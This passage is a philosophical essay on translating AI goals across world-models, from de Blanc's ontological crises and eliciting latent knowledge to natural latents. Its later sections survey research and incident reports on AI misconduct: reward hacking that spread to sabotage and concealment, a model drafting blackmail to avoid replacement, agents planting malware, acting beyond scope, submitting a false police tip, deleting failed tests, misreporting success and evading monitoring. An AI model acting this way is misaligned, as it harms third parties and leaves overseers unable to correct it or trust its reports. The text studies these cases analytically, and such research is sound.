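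The claim about caring doesn't depend on shapelessness, since it would hold even if "cruel" had a one-line definition. Williams's observer and the bully both support it, and nothing in the argument from learning counts against it. It does need some qualification, because a comedian who cares nothing for other people may still avoid cruel jokes to keep his bookings. Some philosophers think that a victim's suffering gives everyone a reason to stop, whatever they care about, but they can agree that a person may see the suffering and be unmoved. The classifier could label the letters and every later case correctly without having any tendency to prevent cruelty, since a school could use it to block cruel messages and a bully could use it to choose which message to send.

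## Keeping a goal when the description of the world changes

The classifier that labelled acts as cruel learned from accounts people wrote in everyday terms. If its owner gave it recordings of air pressure and nerve signals instead, its labels would become worthless, even if the recordings held more information about what had happened. An artificial agent can have the same problem with its own goal. Programmers state the goal in terms of one model of the world. When the agent replaces that model with a better one, the new model may not contain the things the goal mentions.

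Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, used the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent replaces the model of the world in which its goal is defined. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms. Until it translates its goal into the terms of the new model, it cannot tell which states of the world to prefer.

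An agent could avoid such crises if its goal concerned only its own sensor readings, which keep the same form when its model of the world changes. De Blanc rejects this because people who build an agent care about its effect on the world, and the readings are only a proxy for that. An agent meant to heat a room, for example, might tamper with the thermometer if that were easier.

### A longer corridor

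In de Blanc's models, the world is always in one of a finite number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. The agent's goal is a utility function U, which gives each state in the old model a number for how desirable it is. De Blanc translates U into the new model in four steps:

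1. Define a map, φ, from new states to old ones. It may divide a new state between several old ones, for instance by giving two of them a probability of one half each.
2. Define a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. Despite the notation, it need not exactly reverse φ.
3. Adjust both maps until each model predicts, as nearly as possible, what the other predicts.
4. Value each new state by translating it into the old model and applying U, taking an average if φ divides it between several old states. Mathematicians write the result as U∘φ.

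The adjustment in step 3 consists in making this sum as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are tables of the probabilities that action x leads from one state to another in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ are the corresponding tables for sensor readings. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero when they match. To compute the first term, one translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, translates the prediction back, and compares it with the new model's own prediction. The second term compares the sensor readings, and the rest of the sum repeats both comparisons in the opposite direction.

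In De Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them by small changes. The table shows the map from the best of ten runs, and the last column applies that map to a different goal, standing in the third of the four old places.

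| New place | Old place it maps to | Value if the goal was old place 4 | Value if the goal was old place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still goes to the right end, which de Blanc considers the most plausible answer. With the other goal, the new middle place gets half the value of the place next to it. That figure reflects only how the middle place behaves when the agent moves, and nothing in the old goal supports it. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third place because it was under a lamp, it would need to know where the lamp was. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

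### Diamonds and consent

A goal about diamonds should survive a change in physical theory fairly well. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference website about AI alignment, describes programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei, and who build an agent to make as much diamond as possible. In the agent's model, a carbon atom is a basic object labeled 6, and diamond consists of 6s that each bond to exactly four other 6s. When it learns about nuclei, a sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had always had nuclei with six protons, and keep making diamond. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* gives a suitable definition, which counts any nucleus with six protons as carbon, however many neutrons it has.

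An agent that could consider only universes made of indivisible atoms could not revise its list of basic objects to fit the new experiments. Its simplest explanation would be that an enormous computer, built from such atoms, was simulating nuclear physics and sending it the results. It would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer.

Even the easy translation involves a choice. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. An agent that had never heard of neutrons had no view about whether carbon-14 counted, so adding "however many neutrons" to its goal is a new decision to count it. Arbital compares this with the question of whether chimpanzees are persons. People who are used to valuing whole human minds learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of the parts but not others. If they redefine "person" by a list of parts,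 they also decide how much to care about chimpanzees.

Consent is much harder to translate. Suppose the goal of a hospital's computer is that no surgeon operates on a patient who has not consented. In everyday terms, a patient consents if she understands what the surgeon proposes, agrees to it, and could have refused. Now suppose the computer adopts a model that contains only brain processes and what affects them. Understanding becomes a matter of degree, since a frightened patient may repeat every risk correctly without taking it in. "Could have refused" becomes a probability that changes with the dose of a sedative, a look from her husband or a kind word from a nurse. Only some of these influences undermine consent, and nothing in the new model distinguishes them from the rest. Doctors and lawyers already disagree about such cases, so translating the goal would require settling disputes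 that people have not settled.

A reader objects in the comments on Arbital's article that the whole problem comes from the diamond example, which encourages people to write a goal by hand in the terms of a fixed model. A system that learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same method to find programmers after its model of physics changed. This is a good objection for systems that learn their concepts from data, but the difficulty then lies in the learning. The hospital's computer would need examples that distinguish consent from whatever looks like consent to the people who supply the examples.

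### Whether to keep a value at all

People have to decide that a value is worth keeping before they translate it. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for keeping it. He asks readers to imagine that people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. He thinks they should conclude that their bath water is still warm and that its warmth consists of this motion, rather than despair that the universe contains no real warmth. His general rule is that when one thing turns out to consist of another, people should by default feel about the second as they felt about the first.

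Yudkowsky presents this as a recommendation rather than a discovery. Someone confused about warmth could resolve the confusion by valuing the motion of particles, or by ceasing to care about warmth. Both outcomes are consistent, so wanting to be consistent is no reason to prefer either. He appeals instead to the feelings the person still has. This is a reasonable way to persuade human beings, who cannot delete their feelings at will. It would not work on a machine that had already dropped the goal in response to a crisis, because the machine would have no such feelings left. Its designers would have had to provide for the rescue in advance.

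Some rescues are more complicated. If people had always valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fire as one thing, they would have to choose once physics showed that the two were different. If they had come to believe that heat was a fluid and to value the fluid itself, Yudkowsky would have them go back to their feelings about warmth and start again, rather than look for the nearest real fluid, because their theory rested on a factual mistake. He contrasts this with Alice, who believes that property may change hands only by consent, and then realises that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. She can reasonably keep her theory and say that she owns a changing collection of atoms. This clarifies what she owns, but doesn't explain how consent applies to the exchange, since atoms can't consent.

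The computer engineer Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, is less confident that human values can survive such a change. Dai imagines a robot that collects loose change around a house until a prankster replaces its model of the world with particle physics. Its utility function is defined over coins and furniture, so it crashes when given particles. Dai argues that people have learned physics without a similar failure because they never replaced their old model. They still divide the world into themselves, other people and dumb matter, treat pain as something like a label on a person, and use physics only when they need better predictions. An anaesthetist can therefore use chemistry without deciding which movements of particles amount to pain.

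This resembles Sellars's proposal more than de Blanc's, since people keep the manifest image and add science to it. Dai doubts that the arrangement would work in a future where people copied their minds many times or merged them, because the everyday model has no place for a person without clear boundaries. Dai also takes seriously the possibility that no principled translation exists, since evolution assembled human models of the world haphazardly, and that nihilism might then be justified. One commenter replied that learning that apples are made of atoms had never made them hard to eat. But if Dai is right, this is because people don't have to find an apple among the atoms before eating it, whereas an agent that had only the new model would have to.

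### Caring about what nobody can see

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, explains why it is hard even to say what such an agent should be looking for. People's values concern latent variables, things in their model of the world that they infer rather than observe. A woman may want her missing brother to be happy, though she will never find out whether he is. A system that forged cheerful letters from him would fail her, because she wants him to be happy, not just to believe that he is.

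Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, gives a grimmer example. An AI system asks someone to rank possible worlds from pictures, and some of those worlds contain a genocide. The person notices the genocide only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and ranks those worlds low. The system may then learn that people prefer unreported genocides to reported ones.

Telling the system to go by how things are rather than how they look is not enough, because the things people care about belong to their own model of the world, and some of them may not exist. Wentworth asks what a system should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Adopting that person's model would make the system predict the world badly, but a better model would contain no ghosts, so the goal would refer to nothing. Yudkowsky's advice about the heat fluid suggests going back to what lay behind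 the belief, such as loyalty to a dead grandmother. One person might then want to tend her grave, while another might decide that nothing was left to care about. No general method of matching two models could make that choice for them.

Wentworth is more hopeful about concepts like "tree", because examining one tree teaches you something about others. Even an alien with a very different model would therefore have reason to notice the pattern, as Dennett's Martians would with the stockbroker. The problem is to tell which of a person's concepts are like "tree" and which are like "ghost", and then to find what corresponds to them in the world or in another model.

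### Translating or imitating

People might hope to skip this question by training a system to answer in human terms. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain how that could go wrong. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another part, the reporter, can use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases that are simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. It could succeed in either of two ways:

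- **Direct translation:** The reporter finds the answer in the predictor's model and converts it into human terms. If the model records what is at every point in space, the reporter looks for the diamond and answers "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag".
- **Human simulation:** The reporter works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that answer.

Both reporters answer every training question correctly. They give different answers when a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predictor must somehow take the picture into account to forecast the video, so the translator can report that the diamond has gone, while the simulator answers that the diamond is safe. Training may even favour the simulator, because it reproduces any mistakes people make in the training answers.

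Christiano and colleagues try several ways of favouring the translator. One is to prefer the simpler reporter, since a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the translator becomes more complicated as the predictor's model grows and moves away from human concepts, while the simulator stays the same size. Another is to check whether answers are consistent across cases, since a simulator would report a theft in one case and deny it in an almost identical one where the camera missed it. But a more elaborate reporter could learn to give false answers that are consistent with each other. They want a method that works no matter how the predictor reasons, so these counterexamples show how each approach could fail, not how often it would. Christiano put the chance that such a method was possible at perhaps 50 per cent.

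The same two reporters could learn to report whether a patient has consented. Suppose a relative threatens a patient in the car park, and the patient then calmly signs the form in front of a camera. The simulator will report that she consented. In one sense it represents consent very well, since it predicts when people would use the word and what reasons they would give. But those people would take the word back if they heard about the threat. They use it to describe the patient's situation, not how that situation looks on video, so a system that tracks only their first verdict misses part of what they mean.

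### When one model must contain another's concept

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when translation is guaranteed to be possible. Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. Alice explains the observations by a latent variable A, and Bob explains them by a latent variable B. The theorem uses three conditions:

- **Agreement:** Both models give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
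- **Mediation:** Once A is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, and the same holds for B in Bob's model.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out A, and so is X₂ alone.

Given agreement and mediation, Alice can be certain that B determines A, whatever latent variable Bob uses, if and only if A also satisfies redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell use the term "natural latent" for a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

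If A is redundant, X₁ and X₂ always indicate the same value of A. Since they are independent once B is known, they can always agree only if B already fixes that value, so B determines A. For the converse, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. Alice's guarantee then holds only if X₁ determines A. The same argument applies to X₂.

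*Natural Latents: The Concepts* illustrates the idea with two drawings that share their green lines but have different random purple lines. A version with numbers uses two cards, each with a green 0 or 1 and a purple 0 or 1. One coin toss sets the green digit on both cards, and a separate toss sets each purple digit.

| What Alice's variable records | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The green digit | Yes | Yes |
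| The green digit and the first card's purple digit | Yes | No |
| Only the first card's purple digit | No | No |

If Alice records the green digit, Bob's variable must determine it, because the green digit is all that connects the cards. If she also records a purple digit, Bob may have no variable that corresponds to it, since he can explain the connection without it.

Exact cases like this are rare, but the theorem also covers approximate ones. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 tosses. Every bias is equally likely at the start. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, unless the coin is very close to fair. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, where one bit is the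 uncertainty of a fair toss. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority. Temperature is a more useful example. It can be determined from any reasonably large portion of a gas in equilibrium, and distant portions have almost nothing else in common, so a model that explained their connection would have to contain the temperature in some form.

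The guarantee has several limits. Many pairs of observations have no interesting natural latent. Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same two observations and make the same predictions about them. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), a post that Wentworth published before the paper, gives a counterexample in which two agents' predictions match only approximately and the guarantee fails. But a learner with better physics will usually make slightly different predictions from ours. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, so someone still has to find it and work out which of countless natural latents people care about.

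Later work has not removed these limits. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes natural latents as "a first answer" and mentions another approach, Eisenstat's "condensation", which studies how an agent's concepts arise from what it predicts. It also reports a theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel that if an agent succeeds at enough multi-step goals, an accurate predictive model of the environment can be recovered from its behaviour. But that model consists of probabilities for what happens next, so someone would still have to identify what in it corresponds to consent. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth proposes studying abstraction by checking the mathematics against many ordinary physical systems.

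Consent would be a harder test than temperature. The form in the patient's file and the memory of the nurse who watched her both show that she signed, so "she signed" is close to a natural latent. But both may lack any trace of the threat in the car park. Using larger pieces of the world would help, just as Wentworth and Lorell get better results by grouping many die rolls into two batches. The patient's life in the year before the operation and in the year after might both show that she was afraid of her relative. If they don't, a new model could contain "signed" and lack "consented" without violating the theorem.

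### What a perfect translation leaves out

Suppose someone solves all these problems, and the hospital's computer can identify consent in terms of brain processes as reliably as the wisest doctor could with all the facts. Sellars distinguishes describing from intending, and on that distinction the translation preserves what "consent" describes, but not the staff's shared intention that nobody shall operate without it.

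De Blanc's agent still wants to stand at the right end of the corridor after the translation because it wanted to before, so it is not a counterexample. U∘φ combines the old utility function with the map, so translation keeps whatever goal the agent already has, and it would have preserved a wish to trap people in the corridor equally well. An agent that began with only a model of the world would still need to acquire the goal. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), a follow-up to Wentworth's post, accordingly treats getting a system to do what people would want as "an extra problem".

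The form of the goal matters too. A utility function that counted patients who had consented to surgery would give an agent a reason to propose needless operations. One that only penalized operations without consent would be maximized if the hospital never operated. The staff want patients to recover, and they treat consent as a condition on how they pursue that goal. Programmers could write a better function that combined recovery and consent, but they would have to know how the staff would weigh the two in cases no one has met yet.

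### Humans in the service of ants

A system much more capable than people would meet such cases constantly. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, puts humans in the position of the more capable system. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them according to the ants' own concepts, and tells the story through the memoirs of the humans involved. He assumes that this is feasible and asks whether any version of it would satisfy the ants.

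Some of these humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When a disease kills the colonies, these humans don't know what to do, because they have never studied anything beyond their tasks. Others get so much satisfaction from killing anteaters that they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies. These humans know what an anteater is, so their mistake is not one of translation. The ants could not have ruled out anteater farms in advance, because they have no idea what a farm is.

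Stricter rules prevent the farms, but they also prevent cures. If humans are allowed only to give the ants information, they can tell them where to find food but cannot explain a fungus. If humans are allowed to take only actions that ants would recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from its colony but cannot develop an antifungal drug. In another memoir, humans may do anything that leaves certain sacred things unchanged, including the Ant Hill. They fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to keep the ants safe. The ants stay on Earth, although they might have liked to settle other planets in slightly different hills.

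The most respectful humans set up a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would hardly be an ant. If the Council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for them.

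The Council's difficulty resembles the one with the middle place in the corridor. The Council understands every concept the ants have, but most of its options correspond to nothing in the ants' model, so the ants' goals don't determine how to value those options. On Sellars's account, the Council also fails to treat the ants as members of a community who can answer back, and instead cares for them as the Preservation Society cares for cranes.

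People can answer back, which is the main weakness of the analogy. A system that respected them could explain an unfamiliar option, listen to their objections and accept a refusal. Conitzer allows that people might be able to follow a superior system with enough effort and help, but he sees no good reason to be confident that they always could. He points out that physicists still lack an intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. People cannot consent to something they cannot understand, so if explanation failed, the system would have to forgo the option, as the humans forgo the antifungal drug, or decide on people's behalf.

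Conitzer thinks the second choice is less worrying if there are moral facts, since a far more intelligent system would be more likely than we are to discover them. He adds that the system would also have to be inclined to act on those facts, and that people might not like them. If Sellars is right, discovering moral facts could not replace an intention that includes us.

Doctors have to decide for unconscious patients who need urgent treatment. They go by what the patient would probably want, leave whatever can wait until she wakes up, and answer to her afterwards. A system could treat options beyond human understanding in a similar way, provided that people, unlike the ants in Conitzer's story, would eventually learn enough to judge what it had done.

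## What trained AI systems represent and what they act on

De Blanc's agent and the humans who serve Conitzer's ants are imaginary, but researchers can also test systems that have learned from real data. Language models learn first from a large amount of human writing, in which people make promises, hurt each other and argue about who was wrong. Other models learn only from scientific records, such as DNA sequences or the positions of planets, and are the closest anyone has come to building a scientific-image learner.

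### Models that have never met a person

The Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2 in 2025 after training it only to predict the next letter of DNA, using about 9.3 trillion letters from every branch of life. Researchers found patterns of activity inside the model that matched features biologists had already named, such as the boundaries of the coding stretches in a gene. Evo 2 can also pick out mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, that are likely to cause disease, without training on labels that identify the harmful ones. It does this by detecting that a sequence is unlike those evolution has tended to preserve. That standard resembles the one Millikan finds in the honeybee's dance, and it too leaves out how the patient feels about being ill.

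A model trained on scientific data may not learn the science behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts orbits has learned the law of gravity. Kepler could predict the planets' positions because he knew that they move in ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also explains much else.

The researchers used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and turned each into a list of positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect for solar systems it had not seen (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect).

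The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A model that already represented masses and distances should need few examples. But after training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest badly. The researchers next trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found five different formulas for five samples of galaxies, including one that made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). It found Newton's law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

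The test is harsh in one respect, because the force depends on the planet's own mass, and the path reveals little about that mass. A heavy planet and a light one can follow almost the same path. But three of the five formulas also leave out distance, which the model could have worked out from the positions.

Vafa and colleagues also trained models on a corridor much like de Blanc's, with up to five places. The models saw only lists of moves (left, right or stay). With five places, every model's top prediction for the next move was always legal. But when the researchers taught the models new tasks from a few examples, the models often gave different answers for two lists of moves that ended in the same place. On a consistency scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48, and the best model, an older type of network, scored 0.78. A goal about standing in the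 third place would be hard to translate into a model that doesn't reliably keep track of places.

In earlier work mentioned by Vafa and colleagues, a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered his law of gravitation from orbital data, so these failures do not show that orbits contain too little information. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, also traces what such models learn to their inductive biases, the kinds of pattern that a learner's design leads it to favour. The transformer could predict positions without forces, so its training did not push it to find them. By the same reasoning, a model could predict nerve signals very well without forming the concept of a person, and testing its predictions would not show that the concept was missing.

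### What language models recover from human writing

Language models are trained on text that is full of persons, so they don't have to discover persons on their own. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that these models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because people's sense of what matters shapes what they write. He thinks the remaining difficulty is getting the models to apply those values intelligently.

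Writing conveys some features of human concepts better than others. In *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with those of several language models. Some ratings covered non-sensory features, such as how pleasant a thing is, while others covered how far people experience it through senses such as sight or smell, or act on it with body parts such as the hands or mouth. The models matched people best on non-sensory features, less well on sensory ones, and worst on bodily action. Models also trained on images did better on features related to vision. A model trained without images can still place many words correctly, like the learner who has never seen a pink ice cube. The result is fairly encouraging for values, because pleasantness is among the features that models recovered best. But a person who judges whether a remark was cruel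 also draws on knowing how humiliation feels, and ratings of single words do not test that knowledge.

In the Delphi experiment, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Jiang and colleagues trained a language model on 1.7 million moral judgements by people in the United States about everyday situations. The resulting model, Delphi, could often account for changes in context. It judged that killing a bear is wrong, that killing one to save your child is okay, and that killing one to please your child is wrong. It handled new cases better than language models without this training, but it knew little about other cultures and reproduced some common prejudices.

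Delphi gives some support to the claim that a learner can find enough of a pattern in examples to judge new cases. But it doesn't show that an outsider could, because Delphi was trained on a great deal of human writing before it was trained on any judgements. It also doesn't show anything about respecting values, since Delphi only labelled actions and never had to choose one.

Correct answers also don't show what a model uses to produce them, so researchers look at its internal activity. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* describes such a study of an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. In one test, the model worked as an email assistant at a fictional firm. After reading that the firm would soon replace it and that the chief technology officer was having an affair, it drafted a plan to blackmail him. The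 researchers found that a pattern of activity they labelled "desperation" grew stronger under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely.

This is evidence that a concept from the manifest image can help determine a model's behavior, not only its descriptions of people. It doesn't show that the model felt desperate, but it does show that human concepts can influence a model in harmful ways, since a model that has learned how desperate people behave may behave that way too.

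### Narrow training and broad changes in conduct

Developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant by training it further, and experiments show that even a little further training can change its behavior surprisingly broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for help and received code with an unmentioned security flaw. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were malicious, including some saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

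As a control, the researchers trained another copy on the same flawed code, but in these examples the user had asked for flawed code to teach a class about security. That copy did not become malicious. The code was identical, so the difference must have come from what writing it meant in each setting, which was a betrayal of the user in the original examples and what the user wanted in the control.

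A model could hardly respond to that difference without representing something like betrayal. GPT-4o very probably still knew right from wrong after the training. The training probably changed which of the many characters in human writing the model resembled. Researchers at OpenAI supported this explanation in 2025 by identifying an internal pattern, associated with morally dubious characters, that strongly controlled the effect. They also found that a few hundred harmless examples could reverse most of it.

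Something similar can happen without any deliberately harmful examples. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards a model for results, such as code that passes a set of tests, and the model may learn to earn the reward by cheating. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 paper in which Anthropic trained an experimental model on coding tasks from Claude's own development. The model went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do these things. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented this. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other misconduct, much as training on flawed code had not when the code was for a security class.

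According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic also traced the blackmail to human writing on the internet that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself, and says that newer models no longer blackmail. Other misconduct continues, and in case studies from 2026 Anthropic describes agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) that altered records or hid a change to a program, sometimes to protect another model.

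These cases fit Sellars's distinction well. Human writing includes the manifest image's villains as well as its standards, so a model trained on it can learn to represent both cruelty and kindness. Which of the two guides the model's conduct depends on later training.

### Rules that models were following loosely, or not at all

When a model behaves badly, it may have disregarded a rule, misjudged whether the rule applied, or never received it. Several incidents from 2026 let us compare these explanations.

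Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal effects.

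In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model was told not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

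Nobody needs a special instruction not to invent evidence about a murder, and a current language model would almost certainly say that doing so is wrong if someone asked. The model in this case may have treated the page as practice material and the form as just another form to fill in. If so, it failed to apply a norm that it could represent. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports a second case, in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission.

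A more serious set of incidents gives much better evidence, because the researchers replayed them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 decided to plant a malicious program in PyPI, a public library from which programmers worldwide install software. It took hundreds of steps to get the email address and phone number it needed. Fifteen outside systems installed the program, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security firm's database.

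The model's written reasoning described the internet around it as a simulation throughout. Anthropic first took this at face value but withdrew that judgement after several experiments.

The first experiment tested whether the model could recognise the evidence. The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each computer response from the incident by itself, and the copies labelled 79% of the responses as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real in about 1% of its steps. It could therefore tell real systems from simulated ones, but rarely used that ability while pursuing the task.

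In the second experiment, the researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to the plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The model stopped uploading the program by the original route only when a line stated outright that the target was a live host on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

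The third experiment added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The result depended on how recently the model had read the reminder.

| Model's own steps since the reminder | Replays in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model must have understood the rule, because a reminder helped, and it cannot have been wholly indifferent to it, because it stopped nine times out of ten. The figures suggest that the rule influenced the model's choices, but that this influence quickly weakened as the model pursued the task. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and also found it in the other two incidents it examined closely.

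McDowell doubts that seeing a situation rightly can be separated from being moved by it. These results give his view some support, since Mythos 5 classified the same evidence differently when it had a task to finish. But the second experiment counts against his view, because the model carried on as before even after the added signs had led it to acknowledge that the target might be real.

The failures may also have been honest mistakes. The original instructions didn't say which systems were in scope, and a model that has been told it is in a simulation has some reason to believe it. In a separate incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a good part of its failure was a mistake about permission. That explanation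 is weaker for Mythos 5, because an honest mistake should not depend on who is reading, and Mythos 5 was twice as likely to admit possible harm if it was told that the operators wouldn't read its answer (27% against 13%).

Such failures also occur in ordinary work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. In about 2% of them an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it evaded monitoring. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test, then disabled it without saying so. These agents had stated the norm just before breaking it, so it is hard to argue that they had overlooked it. Still, the large majority of sessions contained no such failures.

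### What a test can show about respect for a norm

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which makes such evidence harder to interpret. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, which the company released in November 2026. Investigators using tools that read the model's internal activity found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema complains, Anthropic did not report whether this made the model behave better or worse.

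Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests with how they handled similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially raised or lowered its performance, depending on whether the information was correct.

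A model that represents a test as measuring persistence may push past a warning it would otherwise obey. So some apparent disregard for norms is a misunderstanding of what the situation calls for. This is reassuring about those tests, but it also means that whether a model obeys a warning can depend on how it represents what the people in charge want. Similarly, someone who keeps a promise only when they think the promise is what matters has not fully taken up the intention behind promising.

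### Whether reinforcement learning moves models away from human categories

Reinforcement learning rewards results regardless of which concepts produced them, so a model trained with enough of it might come to depend on categories that no person uses. It would then begin to resemble a scientific-image learner, even though its earlier training included text about persons.

The evidence so far is mostly indirect. Carlsmith points to written reasoning that OpenAI and the research group Apollo published from a study of deceptive models, and says it gives him a creepy sense of a "strange, alien mind". But he also observes that when current models misbehave, it is mostly for reasons people can follow, such as finishing a task or avoiding replacement. Mythos 5 fits this pattern, since its reasoning was biased in a way familiar from people who have already decided what to do.

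Anthropic also looked for the source of this bias in training. Researchers found biased reasoning in reinforcement learning runs, but it did not become more common as the runs went on. Adding more exercises designed to teach good conduct made it rarer. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Reinforcement learning can therefore make conduct better or worse depending on what it rewards. These results do not measure whether a model's concepts are drifting, since a model could keep using the word "honest" as people do while relying on something else to choose its actions.

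### Whether safe conduct needs human concepts

If models did drift, would that make them dangerous? *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that it need not. Carlsmith wrote the essay shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, in reply to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that an AI system with alien drives would be catastrophic once it became powerful enough. His argument runs roughly as follows:

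1. If a system tries to bring about the best possible long-term future by its own lights, a small error in its values can ruin the result, because it will search for the extreme case where the error matters most.
2. People don't need systems of that kind. They need systems that follow instructions and reject dangerous options, such as deceiving their operators or resisting shutdown.
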